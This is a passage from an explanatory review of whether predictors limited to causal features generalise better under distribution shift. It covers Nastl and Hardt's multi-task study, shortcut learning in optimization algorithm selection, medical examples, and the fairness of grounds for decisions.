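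Five tasks included features that the outcome causes. Predictors that used only these features did no better in the training setting than one that always gives the same answer, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new setting. Yet adding these features to the causal or arguably causal ones improved accuracy in the new setting in all five tasks, which Nastl and Hardt call astounding. The analysis of ECGs by Blaas and colleagues helps explain this improvement, because a symptom is a more reliable guide when the predictor also uses the patient's background.

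To check whether they had sorted the features wrongly, the researchers removed features from the causal set and added features to the arguably causal set, one at a time. They also tried 500 random subsets in each of 14 tasks. Almost none of these alternatives beat the full set. This makes individual sorting mistakes less of a concern, although the income task alone has about eight million possible subsets. Sorting the features differently also can't make up for causes that were never recorded.

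The exception was predicting whether students answer questions correctly in an online tutoring program. Predictions for new schools improved without the feature that records which skill a question tests. The skill surely affects whether the answer is right, but the mix of skills differs greatly between schools.

Causal discovery algorithms did not sort the features any better. FCI, the algorithm that Sani and colleagues used to audit a bird classifier, found a cause of the outcome in only one of 14 tasks. It identified high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes, but Nastl and Hardt regard it as an effect of the disease.

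### Whether the shifts were too mild

The study's checks do much less to rule out the possibility that the shifts were mild. In theory, causal predictors have the smallest worst-case error if the features can change without limit and the data contain all direct causes of the outcome. This does not guarantee that they will be the most accurate in a particular setting, such as New England. The theorem of Veitch and colleagues is also limited, because it compares invariant predictors only with each other.

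Nastl and Hardt varied the size of the shift in simulations. Predictors that used all features did best unless the shift was strong and affected only the features that the outcome causes, in which case predictors limited to causal features did better. Nastl and Hardt did not run an equivalent test on real data.

They also suggest that if settings are reweightings of each other, the best predictor in one is the best in all. This is true if only the frequencies of different combinations of features change, but it may not be if the reweighting also depends on the outcome. In the worked example, every combination of watermark and infection occurs in every setting, but the best rule reverses when the watermark takes the opposite value to the district nine times in ten.

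Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, analyze what happens when a developer also has a few labelled cases from the new setting. In their example, a model predicts skin cancer from its causes and two symptoms, and the new population has a different skin tone. One symptom depends on skin tone, so its link with the disease will change. The other symptom's link may or may not stay the same. Using only the causes is safe, but adding the second symptom gives better predictions if its link with the disease is stable.

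For linear models, the number of labelled cases needed to choose reliably between two such predictors provably grows as 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in their average squared errors in the new setting. Ignoring constants, you need about 100 cases if Δ is 0.01 and about 10 if it is 0.1. Large shifts tend to make Δ large, so causal knowledge is most useful when the new setting is very different.

Other recent results are mixed. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) describes a model trained on patients aged 75 or under and tested on older ones. The model did well with causal variables alone, but better when it also used non-causal variables.

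*CAFE* (2026) is more favorable to causal methods. It uses an approximate causal graph to guide the construction of new features. Under artificial shifts that preserved the causal mechanisms, its performance fell about a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest correlation-based methods. On American census data, it kept 91.4–95.2% of its performance across changes of state and year. But CAFE does not use the graph to discard every non-causal feature, so its success does not contradict the 16-task study.

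*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) also found an advantage for causal features. On unfamiliar inputs, the internal features that a language model uses to produce its answer predicted whether the answer was correct more reliably than other internal features did. Researchers can intervene on a language model's internal features, whereas a survey rarely records every cause of a person's income.

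### Shortcuts that did fail

A shift that breaks one particular link can produce the opposite result. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* examines models that predict which of two optimization programs will find the lower point of a mathematical function. Both programs use only the order of the function's values, so stretching the scale unevenly without changing that order doesn't affect how they search. The researchers reran both programs on 240 stretched test problems and got identical results, so the true effect of stretching on their results is known to be zero.

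The predictor receives 59 features computed from sampled values of the function, and stretching changes 23 of them. In the next table, an R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the predictor does no better than always predicting the average.

| Features given to the predictor | R², original problems | R², stretched problems |
|---|---|---|
| All 59 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Only the 36 that stretching cannot change | 0.45 | 0.45 |
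| All features, computed from ranks instead of values | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Both value-based and rank-based features | about 0.85 | 0.25 or less |

The last row shows the reverse of what happened in the 16 tasks. The predictor had all the stable information it needed, but it relied on unstable information that it also had. An ordinary test on the original problems would have ranked the most robust version below the two that failed.

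Because the study defines a shortcut by what happens in deployment, the same feature can be a shortcut for one task and useful for another. Some optimization programs use the values themselves, so stretching a problem changes how well they do on it. For those programs, switching to ranks did not help, and every version did worse on stretched problems than always predicting the average.

The value-based predictor became more robust when it was also trained on stretched problems. On test problems stretched in other ways, its R² was 0.58, compared with at most 0.28 without the extra training. Adding the same number of new, unstretched problems did not produce this improvement, which suggests that more data of the same kind would not have removed the shortcut. However, the stretching is artificial, and the study does not show how often real problems differ in this way. No version did better than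 predicting the average on entirely unfamiliar functions.

Nastl and Hardt point to two medical cases where causal modelling might help. In one, researchers used hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were at low risk and could be treated at home. Patients with asthma had a lower death rate because hospitals admitted them to intensive care. A predictor trained on those records could recommend sending them home, without the treatment that had protected them. Limiting the predictor to causal features would not necessarily prevent this, because asthma did affect survival in those hospitals by changing the treatment. That effect, like the effect of the ward with the contaminated sink, would not carry over to the new setting.

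In the other case, models trained on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 lost much of their accuracy when the hospital changed its information system in 2008. Models that grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity continued to perform well. The instability came from how the data were recorded, as it did with the lettering on the COVID-19 X-rays.

### Predicting failure and judging the grounds of a decision

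When the goal is to predict whether a model will fail in a new setting, a gap is a reason to investigate a feature but not enough to justify removing it. The auditor also has to ask what could change the feature's link with the outcome, such as a new scanner, a different treatment policy or a new record system. If nothing plausible would change that link, removing the feature may only make the predictor less accurate.

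An audit can also be used to judge whether a decision rests on acceptable grounds, and accuracy in new settings does not show whether it does. Nastl and Hardt's causal predictor of income uses only age, sex, race and place of birth. They count race and sex as causes because discrimination affects pay. Suppose a lender used this predictor to decide who gets a loan. Its response to race could match the true effect exactly, making the gap zero, and it could work equally well in every region with the same discrimination. Many people would still object to the decision. They might prefer a predictor that used education and hours worked, which are only arguably causal.

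A feature with a large gap can still be an acceptable basis for a prediction. Lung opacity does not cause COVID-19, but few patients would object to a diagnosis based on it.

A feature's effect on the prediction matters more than its effect on the outcome when the question is about the grounds for a model's decision. An auditor can check whether a different entry in the race column would have changed a decision by changing the entry and rerunning the model, without knowing what causes income. This measures only the direct effect. If the model uses place of birth as a stand-in for race, the auditor also needs to know how the two are related.

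Predicting accurately can conflict with avoiding the use of sensitive information. Reddy and colleagues recommend learning as much as possible from the relationships within each setting, but only where there is no concern that the model will exploit sensitive information. Marital status, for example, improved predictions of income in New England. An economist forecasting tax revenue has good reason to keep it, but accuracy alone does not justify a lender in turning someone down for being unmarried.
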